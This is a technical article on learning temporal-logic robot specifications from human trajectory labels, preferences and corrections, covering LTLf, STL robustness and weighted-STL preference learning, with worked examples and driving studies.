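# Learning temporal-logic specifications from trajectory preferences, active queries and human corrections

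## Temporal logic, robustness scores and the forms of human feedback

A temporal-logic specification is a formula that defines how a system must behave over time, including what must always hold, what must eventually hold, and in what order things must happen. Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) to computer science in 1977 as a language for describing program behaviour. Engineers now use it and its descendants to verify software, monitor running systems and tell robots what to do. A delivery robot's specification might mean "always stay at least half a metre from people, and eventually reach the desk", written in symbols that a planning program can use directly.

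Writing a temporal-logic formula takes training in logic and close knowledge of the robot's surroundings. People who lack both can still recognise behaviour they like, and specification learning relies on that ability. A program shows a person trajectories, each the record of one execution over time. The person labels a trajectory acceptable or unacceptable, says which of two they prefer, or corrects the robot while it moves. The program then looks for a formula that fits this feedback.

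### Why learn a formula instead of a reward

A more familiar thing to learn is a reward function, which gives a reinforcement learning agent a number at each step. The agent tries to maximize the sum of these numbers, usually discounting later ones. Standard reward functions are Markovian, meaning that the number depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Many ordinary instructions depend on that history. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) uses a small grid world in which an agent must reach a yellow recharging tile without touching red lava. If it steps on blue water, it must also visit a brown drying tile before it recharges. Whether the agent may step on yellow therefore depends on whether it is wet, which can't be determined from the yellow tile itself. The agent needs two bits of memory: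 whether it is wet now, and whether it has ever recharged while wet.

Adding those two bits to the state would make a Markovian reward work again. But a learner does not know in advance which bits matter, and storing the whole history makes the number of states grow exponentially.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markovian reward, whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies (rules for choosing actions), an ordering of policies or an ordering of trajectories. One of their examples has two states with two actions each, and the task permits every policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. Any reward that makes all three permitted policies optimal must make the two actions equally good in each state, so it makes the forbidden policy optimal too. A suitable reward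 does exist if the permitted policies only have to beat the forbidden one and need not be equally good, so how severe the limit is depends on what the reward is required to do. The theorem does not establish how common such tasks are. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for further classes of task, including risk-sensitive ones.

Formulas are also easy to combine, because a trajectory either satisfies a formula or does not. Let $\varphi(\xi)=1$ if trajectory $\xi$ satisfies $\varphi$ and $0$ if not. The conjunction of two tasks is then the minimum of their two values, so an agent scores 1 only by doing both. Adding two rewards does not guarantee this, because the result depends on their relative scales and on the discount. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues show that the discount can cause problems even for a single task. They fitted a reward for "recharge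 while avoiding lava" to demonstrations, and an agent maximising it with a discount factor of 0.69 behaved properly. When they removed one charging tile from the map and changed nothing else, the highest-scoring path ran through the lava. The formula "never touch red, and reach yellow" rejects that path on either map. This is a single constructed case, and another discount factor would fix it, but someone would first have to notice the fault.

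Formulas also cannot directly express some goals. For example, "run as fast as possible" has no yes-or-no test of success, although one can sometimes replace it with a task that has one, such as winning a race.

The third common argument for formulas, that people can read them, is much weaker than the literature tends to assume. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 people whether a given specification would always lead to a win in a grid-based game of capture the flag. Participants chose among three answers (valid, invalid because no plan can meet it, invalid because it permits a loss) and were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points, compared with 33% for uniform guessing. Rewriting the formula as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference. When a specification did permit a loss, people were wrong more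 often than right, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried standard teaching methods. Their participants were right 65% of the time, with no significant difference between the groups that were taught and the group that was not.

In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), however, participants with no training in logic could express behaviour as temporal-logic queries through an interface and understand the results. This is easier than checking a learned formula, because it does not require them to foresee every plan that the formula permits. Software can read a learned formula and a planner can act on it, but it is doubtful that the person who supplied the feedback can check it by eye. This is a good reason to ask people about trajectories rather than formulas.

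### Linear temporal logic on finite traces

The simplest of the logics treats each step of an execution as a set of true statements. A proposition is a statement that is either true or false at a given step, such as *pickup* or *deliver*. A trace $\pi=\pi_0\pi_1\cdots\pi_n$ lists, for each step, the propositions that hold there. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, set out the variant now known as LTLf, which judges traces that end. Every proposition $p$ is a formula. If $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are formulas, then so are $\neg\varphi$ ("not"), $\varphi\wedge\psi$ ("and"), $\mathbf X\varphi$ ("next") and $\varphi\,\mathbf U\,\psi$ ("until"). The rules for when a formula holds at position $i$ of a trace are:

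$$\begin{aligned}
\pi,i\models p &\iff p\in\pi_i\\
\pi,i\models\neg\varphi &\iff \pi,i\not\models\varphi\\
\pi,i\models\varphi\wedge\psi &\iff \pi,i\models\varphi \text{ and } \pi,i\models\psi\\
\pi,i\models\mathbf X\varphi &\iff i<n \text{ and } \pi,i+1\models\varphi\\
\pi,i\models\varphi\,\mathbf U\,\psi &\iff \text{for some } j \text{ with } i\le j\le n,\ \pi,j\models\psi,\\
&\qquad\ \text{ and } \pi,k\models\varphi \text{ for all } i\le k<j
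\end{aligned}$$

"Eventually", written $\mathbf F\varphi$, abbreviates $\textit{true}\,\mathbf U\,\varphi$, and "always", written $\mathbf G\varphi$, abbreviates $\neg\mathbf F\neg\varphi$. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0.

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, give an example that exercises most of these rules. A service robot should follow every pickup with a later delivery, with no other pickup in between:

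$$\mathbf G(\textit{pickup}\rightarrow\mathbf X(\neg\textit{pickup}\ \mathbf U\ \textit{deliver})).$$

A trace with a pickup at one step and a delivery at the next satisfies it. A one-step trace with both a pickup and a delivery violates it, because $\mathbf X$ requires a next position and there is none. Two pickups in a row followed by a delivery also violate it, because the second pickup occurs before the delivery required by the first.

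Carrying a formula over from infinite to finite traces can also easily change the requirement it expresses. On infinite traces, $\mathbf{GF}\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds infinitely often. On finite traces, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, $\mathbf{GF}\varphi$ and $\mathbf{FG}\varphi$ both mean only that $\varphi$ holds at the last step.

Every LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a finite-state machine that reads the trace one step at a time and accepts if it stops in an accepting state (*Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, 2026). The pickup formula needs only three states: nothing owed (accepting), delivery owed, and failed for good. For other formulas, the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, according to *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023). *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal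 Temporal Logics* (2026) notes that large automata can obscure the task they came from. Some DFAs have no equivalent LTLf formula, such as the two-state automaton that accepts exactly the traces of even length. A learner that searches over automata therefore searches a larger space than one that searches over formulas.

### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Propositions are a poor fit for distances and speeds. Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces them with numerical predicates of the form $f(s(t))\ge 0$, where $s(t)$ is the vector of measurements at time $t$, and it puts time intervals on the temporal operators. So $\mathbf F_{[0,30]}\varphi$ requires $\varphi$ at some time within the next 30 steps. The ways of building a formula are otherwise much the same, without "next" (the bars separate the permitted forms):

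$$\varphi ::= \top \mid \mu \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi\wedge\varphi \mid \varphi\,\mathbf U_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$$

where $\top$ is "true" and $\mu$ is a predicate.

A yes-or-no verdict wastes information in this setting. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, take the requirement $x\le c$. A signal that exceeds $c$ by a hair and one that exceeds it enormously both count as violations, even though the first might be sensor noise. Their remedy, which reformulates an earlier measure by Fainekos and Pappas, is robustness: a number that is positive when the trajectory satisfies the formula, negative when it violates it, and larger in size when the verdict is less marginal. The definition follows the structure of the formula, and over discrete time steps it reads:

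$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(s,\top,t)&=\infty\\
\rho(s,\mu,t)&=f(s(t))\\
\rho(s,\neg\varphi,t)&=-\rho(s,\varphi,t)\\
\rho(s,\varphi\wedge\psi,t)&=\min\big(\rho(s,\varphi,t),\ \rho(s,\psi,t)\big)\\
\rho(s,\varphi\,\mathbf U_{[a,b]}\psi,t)&=\max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\min\Big(\rho(s,\psi,t'),\ \min_{t''\in[t,t')}\rho(s,\varphi,t'')\Big)
\end{aligned}$$

For the derived operators this gives

$$\rho(s,\mathbf G_{[a,b]}\varphi,t)=\min_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(s,\varphi,t'),\qquad \rho(s,\mathbf F_{[a,b]}\varphi,t)=\max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(s,\varphi,t').$$

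*Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) describes "always" as a conjunction over time, so its robustness score is the lowest value over the time interval. "Eventually" is a disjunction and takes the highest value.

An invented example will make the arithmetic concrete. A robot carries a cup to a desk. It must always stay at least 0.5 m from a person and at least 0.2 m from a shelf, and it must eventually reach the desk:

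$$\varphi=\mathbf G(d_{\text{person}}-0.5\ge 0)\ \wedge\ \mathbf G(d_{\text{shelf}}-0.2\ge 0)\ \wedge\ \mathbf F(\text{at desk}).$$

Three trajectories all reach the desk. The margin in each "always" clause is the closest approach minus the threshold.

| Trajectory | Closest to person | Person margin | Closest to shelf | Shelf margin | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 m | 0.8 | 0.3 m | 0.1 | 0.1 |
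| B | 0.8 m | 0.3 | 0.6 m | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.4 m | −0.1 | well clear | positive | −0.1 |

For A, $\min(0.8,0.1)=0.1$; for B, $\min(0.3,0.4)=0.3$; C breaks the person rule by 10 cm and scores −0.1.

The desk clause never sets the score because it counts as plus infinity once the robot arrives. Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, used the same approach for a rule that a car must stop at a stop sign. The predicate "speed equals zero" can never score above 0, so under the plain definition even a perfect stop would give an overall score of 0, which does not settle whether the formula holds. They first checked that every trajectory obeyed the rule and then gave the speed predicate infinite robustness, which takes it out of the minimum.

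Robustness is a safety margin. If a trajectory scores $r>0$, changing every predicate's value by less than $r$ at every moment cannot make it violate the specification. A would still satisfy the specification if the measured distances were off by less than 10 cm, and B would if they were off by less than 30 cm.

The score omits information that matters just as much for learning from people, because it depends only on the tightest clause at its tightest moment. If A moved another metre from the person, its score would stay at 0.1. Donzé and Maler show that the score also ignores some differences in timing. For "eventually $x>0$", a signal that stays high for most of the interval, one with a single short spike of the same height, and one that reaches that height just before the deadline all get the same score. They define a separate time robustness to address this. The minimum also compares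 the clauses' values directly, even when their units differ. In the stop-sign scenario, one formula combines a distance, an acceleration and a rate of change of acceleration.

So the score ranks B above A, but a person who dislikes having robots nearby may well prefer A. That preference is consistent with the formula, which only determines which trajectories are acceptable. The ranking comes from using the plain minimum as the score, and nobody chose it deliberately.

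### What the learner may not know

"Learning a specification" covers several problems, depending on what the learner is missing. It may not know the structure of the formula, such as whether the shelf matters or whether one event has to precede another. Or it may know the structure but not the thresholds, and have to find the two numbers 0.5 and 0.2. Replacing every constant in a formula with a parameter makes each formula of that shape a point in a space of numbers, so the search can use distances and directions in that space.

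In other cases, the rules may be known but not their weights. Weighted STL attaches positive weights to subformulas and time instants. A weight on the shelf clause, for example, can rescale that clause's margin before the minimum is taken. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) reports that no choice of weights can rank a violating trajectory above a satisfying one. Changing a threshold, however, can change which trajectories satisfy the specification. Raising the person threshold from 0.5 m to 0.9 m makes B a violation, and lowering it to 0.3 m makes C acceptable.

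Finally, the robot may be unable to achieve all of its goals. If someone is standing in front of the desk, for example, it could wait or leave the cup on a side table. Each outcome has its own formula, and the learner must determine how the formulas rank in importance.

### Labels, comparisons and corrections

In a membership query, a person says whether one trajectory satisfies the specification they have in mind. This label rules out every candidate formula that classifies the trajectory differently.

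A comparison, the answer to which of two trajectories a person prefers, has no logical content until one assumes something about how preference relates to acceptability. Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, assume that a person never prefers an unacceptable trajectory to an acceptable one. Writing $x\preceq y$ for "$y$ is at least as good as $x$",

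$$x\preceq y\ \Rightarrow\ \varphi(x)\le\varphi(y).$$

Each trajectory can be acceptable or unacceptable, so there are four ways to judge a pair. If a person prefers A to B, that rules out only the case where B is acceptable and A is not. Both may be acceptable, both may be unacceptable, or only A may be acceptable. A label on either trajectory would rule out two of the four cases. If the person says the two are equally good, both must get the same verdict. If the person says they cannot be compared, no case is ruled out.

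The candidates that survive every answer so far make up the version space. For a class $\mathcal L$ of formulas and a set $S$ of labelled trajectories, with $y=1$ for acceptable, it is

$$V_{\mathcal L}(S)=\{\psi\in\mathcal L \mid \xi\models\psi \text{ if and only if } y=1,\ \text{for all }(\xi,y)\in S\},$$

and comparisons shrink it further through the implication above. Take three candidates for the cup robot that differ only in their thresholds for person and shelf: (0.5, 0.2), (0.9, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.4). The person prefers A to B. The candidate with the 0.4 m shelf rule accepts B and rejects A, which passes within 0.3 m of the shelf, so it drops out. The other two remain. If the person now labels B acceptable, the candidate with the 0.9 m person rule goes as well, since B comes within 0.8 m, and only (0.5, 0.2) is left.

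In general, comparisons alone cannot eliminate every incorrect candidate formula. A formula that accepts every trajectory and one that rejects every trajectory are both consistent with any set of preferences, so if they are among the candidates, only labels can remove them. A comparison also eliminates nothing when every candidate accepts both trajectories. It can still provide information about weights, which labels cannot, because weights never change whether a formula accepts a trajectory.

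Shah and colleagues justify asking for comparisons by citing earlier studies in which people made fewer mistakes when comparing than when labelling, and liked comparing better. They treat the choice between the two as a trade-off between accuracy and information. Their assumption about preference can fail, though. A person in a hurry might well choose a fast trajectory that brushes past someone over a slow one that keeps its distance, and the learner would then reject the correct formula.

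A correction is a physical or spoken change that a person makes to what the robot is doing during a task. It shows at least that the person prefers the corrected motion to the planned one, so it can be treated as a comparison in which the person supplies one of the two trajectories. A stronger interpretation is that the plan broke a rule the robot did not have. The difference affects what the robot learns. If someone pushes the robot from 0.8 m to 1.3 m away from them, the 0.5 m threshold stays the same under the weaker interpretation but rises under the stronger one.

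Classical learning theory also includes equivalence queries, in which the learner presents a whole formula and the teacher either confirms that it is exactly right or supplies a counterexample, a trajectory on which the formula and the intended specification disagree. Non-experts can hardly be expected to answer such queries. At one stage in the pickup example, the hypothesis of Roy and Huang's learner was $\mathbf G(\textit{pickup}\rightarrow\mathbf{FX}\,\textit{deliver})$. To reject it, a user would have to see from the symbols that it permits two pickups in a row, whereas a user shown a trace with two pickups in a row only has to say that the trace is wrong. The capture-the-flag results suggest that people would often approve a faulty formula, and with some confidence.

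For a finite set of candidate formulas, membership queries are enough in principle to find the right one. The learner picks two candidates that disagree on some trajectory and asks about that trajectory. The answer rules out at least one of them, so $n$ candidates with different meanings take at most $n-1$ questions. For infinite classes, learners usually try simpler formulas first and rely on equivalence queries to guarantee that they have found the right one. In practice, an equivalence query means testing the formula on sampled trajectories.

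### Allowing for inconsistent answers

Elimination is unforgiving, since a single wrong label deletes the right formula for good. One response is to detect sets of answers that contradict one another, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, and to ignore them, which Shah and colleagues do for a limited number of errors. Another is to treat answers as evidence of varying strength. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers A to B is a logistic function of the difference in score:

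$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

A person is equally likely to prefer either of two trajectories with equal scores, and will almost certainly prefer the higher-scoring one if the gap is large. Karagulle and colleagues (2024) use the weighted robustness of a trajectory as $r$, with the formula fixed and the weights unknown.

With the plain robustness scores of the cup example, the chance that someone prefers A to B is $1/(1+e^{0.2})\approx 0.45$, which is close to a coin toss. Multiplying every score by 10 lowers the chance to $1/(1+e^{2})\approx 0.12$. The ranking stays the same, but the model now assumes that people follow it more consistently. The scale of the scores is therefore a modelling choice, and Karagulle and colleagues tune it explicitly. The scale also determines how much one answer can change the learner's estimate. If one candidate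 scores A 2 points above B and another scores B 2 points above A, a choice of A shifts the odds towards the first candidate by a factor of $e^{2}\approx 7.4$. The second becomes less likely but is not ruled out, and later answers can make it more likely again.

On the unscaled scores, the model gives a 40% chance that someone prefers C, which comes too close to a person, over B, which breaks no rule, although the logical reading of comparisons makes that answer impossible. Karagulle and colleagues avoid this conflict by asking only about trajectories that already satisfy the traffic rules, so no answer can count in favour of breaking one. An impatient passenger's answers can change the order of A and B, but no set of answers can give C a higher learned score than either.

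## Fitting the weights of a known formula to pairwise comparisons

Learning from comparisons is simplest when the formula and its thresholds are already known. For the cup robot, the learner then only has to rank the trajectories that obey the rules. Plain robustness ranks B above A, but a person who dislikes having robots nearby prefers A. Weighted STL adds adjustable weights to the robustness score, so the learner can change the ranking without changing the rules.

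### Weights on clauses and on moments

*Specifying User Preferences Using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020) introduced weighted STL, with weights that users would set by hand. One motive was to express preferences about timing. If a signal has to rise above 0 within five steps, unweighted STL gives the signals 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 the same robustness, although most people would rather have the task done early. Another motive was to handle conflicts between rules. In one example, a car has to reach a goal, stay in its lane and avoid a blocked stretch of that lane. Every route breaks a rule, and the weights determine which violation is less bad.

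Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, treated the weights as unknowns and learned them from comparisons. They used a simpler score than Mehdipour and colleagues, in which each weight multiplies the value beneath it:

$$\begin{aligned}
r(s,\mu,t)&=f(s(t))\\
r(s,\neg\varphi,t)&=-r(s,\varphi,t)\\
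r(s,\varphi_1\wedge^{w}\varphi_2,t)&=\min\big(w_1\,r(s,\varphi_1,t),\ w_2\,r(s,\varphi_2,t)\big)\\
r(s,\varphi_1\vee^{w}\varphi_2,t)&=\max\big(w_1\,r(s,\varphi_1,t),\ w_2\,r(s,\varphi_2,t)\big)\\
r(s,\mathbf G^{w}_{[a,b]}\varphi,t)&=\min_{k\in[a,b]}\ w_k\,r(s,\varphi,t+k)\\
r(s,\mathbf F^{w}_{[a,b]}\varphi,t)&=\max_{k\in[a,b]}\ w_k\,r(s,\varphi,t+k)
\end{aligned}$$

"Until" has two sets of weights, one for each of its parts, inside the same maximum of minima as before. All weights are strictly positive, and predicates and negations have none. If every weight is 1, the result is plain robustness. To reward early completion, one can give "eventually" a weight of $0.9^k$ at step $k$. The signal that reaches 1 at step 1 then scores 0.9, and the one that reaches 1 at step 5 scores $0.9^5\approx 0.59$.

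### Why no weighting favours a violation

Multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign, and this alone keeps rule-breaking trajectories below rule-abiding ones. The proof works upward from the predicates. A predicate has no weight, so its weighted and plain scores are equal. Negation flips both signs together. For a conjunction, suppose the weighted and plain scores of each part already agree in sign. The minimum of $w_1r_1$ and $w_2r_2$ is positive exactly when both parts score above zero, negative exactly when at least one part scores below zero, and zero otherwise. The plain minimum follows the same pattern. Swapping minimum for maximum gives the argument for disjunction, and the temporal operators are only minima and maxima over time. So for every choice of positive weights,

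$$\operatorname{sign} r(s,\varphi,t)=\operatorname{sign}\rho(s,\varphi,t).$$

A trajectory with positive robustness therefore scores higher than one with negative robustness under every weighting. Trajectory C comes 10 cm too close to the person, so even if the learner shrinks the person weight to a millionth, C scores $-0.0000001$, which is still below the positive scores of A and B. If someone says they prefer C to B, no weights can reproduce that answer, and the learner has to count it as an error.

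Mehdipour and colleagues proved more generally that any rule for combining scores keeps this property if its result has the same sign as the minimum (for "and" and "always") or the maximum (for "or" and "eventually") whenever that minimum or maximum isn't zero.

The guarantee covers only the rules in the formula. The cup robot's formula has no clause about speed, so a trajectory that passes a person at high speed satisfies it if the distance is 0.6 m. A user who does not see the danger may well prefer that trajectory, and the sign argument does not prevent the learned weights from ranking it first. Setting a threshold too low has the same effect. If the person rule required a distance of only 0.3 m, C could also rank first.

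### The cup robot with weights

Let $w_p$ be the weight on the person clause and $w_s$ the weight on the shelf clause. The desk clause still counts as plus infinity once the robot arrives, so

$$r(A)=\min(0.8\,w_p,\ 0.1\,w_s),\qquad r(B)=\min(0.3\,w_p,\ 0.4\,w_s).$$

| $w_p$ | $w_s$ | Score of A | Score of B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | B |
| 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | B |
| 1 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | tie |
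| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | A |
| 1 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.3 | A |

A wins exactly when $w_s>3w_p$. In that case, B scores at most $0.3\,w_p$, while both of A's weighted margins exceed $0.3\,w_p$. Otherwise, A scores at most $0.1\,w_s$, and both of B's weighted margins are at least $0.1\,w_s$.

So the weighting that suits someone who wants the robot to keep away from people has a large weight on the *shelf*. The score is the smallest weighted margin, and a large shelf weight raises the shelf margin enough that the person margin sets the score. With $w_p=1$ and $w_s=5$, 10 cm of spare room at the shelf counts as much as 50 cm around the person. Raising the person weight to 5 instead only increases B's lead.

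The effect reverses once a trajectory violates a clause, because a larger weight makes a negative score more negative. It also reverses under a maximum, where a larger weight makes a satisfied alternative, or an early moment, more attractive. A clause with a learned weight of 5 can therefore matter very little or a great deal, depending on the operator above it and whether the trajectory satisfies it.

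Mehdipour and colleagues avoided this problem. They divide the weights by their sum, giving each clause of a conjunction a share $\bar w_i$ between 0 and 1. They then multiply a clause's score by $1-\bar w_i$ if the trajectory satisfies it and by $\bar w_i$ if it does not. In one of their examples, a signal must stay above 1 and below 3, with weights 4 and 2, so the shares are 2/3 and 1/3. A signal that satisfies both clauses by 0.25 scores $\min(\tfrac13\times0.25,\ \tfrac23\times0.25)\approx0.08$, and the more important clause sets the score. A signal that breaks only the first clause, by 0.5, scores −0.33. One that breaks only the second, by 0.75, scores −0.25, so it ranks higher despite the larger violation. In the cup example without the desk clause, this rule multiplies each satisfied margin by the other clause's share. A then wins when the *person* weight is more than three times the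 shelf weight, which matches how most people would expect the weights to work.

Their paper also has a version that drops the minimum. When a trajectory satisfies every clause, its score is the weighted geometric mean of the margins, so every clause contributes. For the person and shelf clauses, A beats B when

$$0.8^{\bar w_p}\,0.1^{\bar w_s}>0.3^{\bar w_p}\,0.4^{\bar w_s},$$

that is, when the person clause has a share of more than about 0.59. Both versions pass the sign test, so neither gives up the safety guarantee. The learning work described below nevertheless uses plain multiplication under a minimum, and readers of its learned weights have to bear the reversal in mind.

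### Scale, and scores stuck at zero

The conditions on the cup weights involve only their ratio. If a learner doubles both, every score doubles and the ranking stays the same. The same is true of any formula. Multiplying the weights of the outermost weighted operator by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies every trajectory's score by $\alpha$, a property Karagulle and colleagues call root-level homogeneity. Weights that fit the comparisons can therefore grow without limit and still fit them, which is awkward for a search program.

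They proved that a search can ignore weights above 1. Their example is the formula "eventually, at one of four steps, $-s_1\ge0$ and $s_2\ge0$", with weights 1.5, 0.3, 3 and 1.2 on the steps and 1 and 2 on the two conditions. Dividing the condition weights by their maximum gives 0.5 and 1. Multiplying the step weights by 2, which gives 3, 0.6, 6 and 2.4, then keeps every trajectory's score the same. Dividing the step weights by their own maximum, 6, gives 0.5, 0.1, 1 and 0.4. This also divides every score by 6, so the trajectories stay in the same order. The same procedure works on any formula, from the innermost layer outward, so if some weights fit the comparisons, some weights between 0 and 1 do too.

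The scale of the weights can be ignored only if the learner is scored by the number of pairs it orders correctly. In the Bradley-Terry model, the outermost weights also determine how consistent the person's choices are assumed to be.

Equality predicates cause a different problem. Because the stop-sign rule includes the predicate "speed equals zero", even a perfect stop scores 0, and changing the weights cannot change that score. All trajectories that obey the rule therefore tie, so comparisons between them provide no information about the weights. Karagulle and colleagues replace the predicate with a signal that is plus infinity when the speed is zero and minus infinity otherwise. The remaining clauses then determine how the trajectories that obey the rule are ranked. Trajectories that break the rule score minus infinity, so they still rank last, but the score no longer distinguishes a car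 that rolls slowly through the stop from one that never brakes.

Their stop-sign formula also requires that speed never be negative. Taken literally, that clause has the same defect, because its margin is zero whenever the car is at rest. It needs the same treatment or a small tolerance.

### Searching for weights

The learning problem starts from a fixed formula and $P$ comparisons, each consisting of a preferred trajectory $s_i^+$ and a rejected one $s_i^-$. Ideally, every preferred trajectory would outscore its rival. People contradict themselves and the formula may not suit them, so the learner maximises the number of pairs it gets right:

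$$\max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{P}\mathbf 1\big[\,r(s_i^+,\varphi_w)>r(s_i^-,\varphi_w)\,\big].$$

To see how comparisons narrow down the weights, add a compromise trajectory D to the cup example, with a person margin of 0.5 and a shelf margin of 0.15. The answer "A over B" requires $w_s/w_p>3$. The answer "D over A" requires $w_s/w_p<5$. Together they confine the ratio to the range between 3 and 5. A person who prefers B to A and A to D, and so ranks the compromise last, would need a ratio below 3 and above 5 at once. No weights satisfy both answers, and the best the learner can do is to get one of them right. (Which rankings a given formula can represent is the subject of the 2026 paper by Karagulle and colleagues.)

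The number of correct pairs changes only in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent has nothing to follow. For this reason Karagulle and colleagues replaced the count with a smooth loss:

$$\mathcal L(w)=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{1}{1+e^{M\left(r(s_i^+)-r(s_i^-)-\epsilon\right)}}+\log\!\big(1+\theta\,e^{\|w\|^2-\|w_0\|^2}\big).$$

When $M$ is large, each term of the sum is close to 0 if the preferred trajectory wins by more than the small margin $\epsilon$, and close to 1 otherwise. The last term discourages the weights from growing much larger than their starting values $w_0$, which homogeneity would otherwise allow.

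The method also needs smooth substitutes for the minimum and maximum, and these can break the sign argument. One common substitute for the minimum is an average that weights each value $x$ by $e^{-\beta x}$, which favours smaller values. With $\beta=1$, the "minimum" of −0.1 and 1 is about 0.17, so a violation gets a positive score. With $\beta=10$ it is almost exactly −0.1. Karagulle and colleagues set their softness coefficient to $10^{10}$, which makes the smoothing negligible. They note that a lower value can help the search converge but may invalidate the guarantee. Scoring trajectories with the exact minimum and maximum after the search would restore the guarantee.

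Their other solver, which is much cruder, draws sets of weights uniformly between 0 and 1, scores every pair with each set and keeps the best set. This works only because the weights are bounded, since it is impossible to sample uniformly from an unbounded set. In the cup example, the weights with a ratio between 3 and 5 fill one fifteenth of the unit square, so about 67 of 1,000 draws would fall in the right region. With one weight for every time step, that region can be a far smaller share of the space. Karagulle and colleagues also looked for weights that separate the two trajectories in a pair by more than 5% of the full range of scores, so that a controller built on the formula would reflect the preference more robustly.

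### Two driving studies with eight participants

Karagulle and colleagues tested both solvers on people's preferences in two simulated driving scenarios. In the first, a car approaches a stop sign and has to come to a complete stop. In the second, a car approaches a crosswalk with a pedestrian on it and has to stay short of the crosswalk until the pedestrian has gone, while keeping below a speed limit. For each scenario, the researchers simulated 100 trajectories that all obey the formula, made 50 pairs of visibly different trajectories, and asked eight participants aged 25 to 35 which trajectory in each pair they preferred. To measure the participants' consistency, the researchers asked the 50 stop-sign questions twice.

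For each participant they split the pairs at random ten times, into 35 for training and 15 for testing. Two ordinary preference models served as baselines, a Bradley-Terry model and a support vector machine (a standard classifier). Both described each trajectory by its energy in five frequency bands and its plain robustness. The percentages of pairs that each method ordered correctly, averaged over participants and splits, were:

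| Method | Stop sign, training | Stop sign, test | Pedestrian, training | Pedestrian, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted STL, random sampling | 81.2 | 77.0 | 91.5 | 91.4 |
| Weighted STL, gradient descent | 80.2 | 72.4 | not run | not run |
| Bradley-Terry | 82.7 | 75.7 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| Support vector machine | 78.9 | 76.7 | 88.3 | 88.7 |

On the stop-sign test pairs, random sampling, Bradley-Terry and the support vector machine are too close to rank. Each test set has only 15 answers, so one answer changes accuracy by 6.7 points, and the ten splits reuse the same 50 answers. On the pedestrian pairs, weighted STL leads by about 3 points, which is suggestive at best with eight people. Restricting the learner to weights on a traffic rule seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly here. All the methods did worse on test pairs for participants who answered less consistently.

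Karagulle and colleagues found that gradient descent generalised worse than drawing 1,000 random sets of weights, even though they ran it from eleven starting points and reported the best pair of training and test accuracies. On the more complex pedestrian formula, it converged too slowly to be worth running.

The safety comparison produced much larger gaps. For one participant in the stop-sign scenario, Karagulle and colleagues simulated 100 trajectories that break the rule and paired each with one that obeys it. After training only on pairs in which both trajectories obeyed the rule, Bradley-Terry picked the law-abiding trajectory in 40% of the test pairs and the support vector machine in 31%, both below the 50% expected by chance. Adding 50 safe-unsafe pairs to the training data raised these figures to 87% and 100%. Weighted STL scored 100% both times. This score follows from the sign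 argument, so it confirms that the program works but is no further evidence about the method.

The baselines' failure is easy to fix. A program could discard every trajectory that violates the formula and let any preference model rank the rest, which would give the same guarantee. The stronger argument for weighted STL is that it combines the rules and the preferences in a single score, which a planner can maximise directly.

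Karagulle and colleagues say participants could find comparing even 50 pairs overwhelming, which is a reason to choose the questions carefully instead of using a fixed list.

### An exact solver

Random draws and gradient descent cannot show that no better weights exist. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic with Applications* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear program. The constraints and objective of such a program are linear, and some variables must be whole numbers. Given enough time, solvers for these programs can prove that a solution is optimal.

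A minimum is not linear, but a yes-or-no variable can express it. To make $z$ equal to $\min(a,b)$, the standard encoding uses a variable $\delta$ that is 0 or 1 and a very large constant $M$:

$$z\le a,\qquad z\le b,\qquad z\ge a-M(1-\delta),\qquad z\ge b-M\delta.$$

If $\delta=1$, the third constraint forces $z$ up to $a$ and the fourth has no effect. If $\delta=0$, only the fourth applies. Another binary variable for each comparison can indicate whether the preferred trajectory scores higher, and the program maximises the sum of these variables.

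Products of weights are the harder obstacle. When one weighted operator sits inside another, the score multiplies the unknown weight of a time step by the unknown weight of a clause, so the constraint is not linear. Logarithms would turn these products into sums, but only positive numbers have logarithms, and a trajectory that satisfies a formula usually has many negative values inside it. For example, a robot that must eventually reach a desk is away from the desk at most time steps, and the value at each of those steps is negative.

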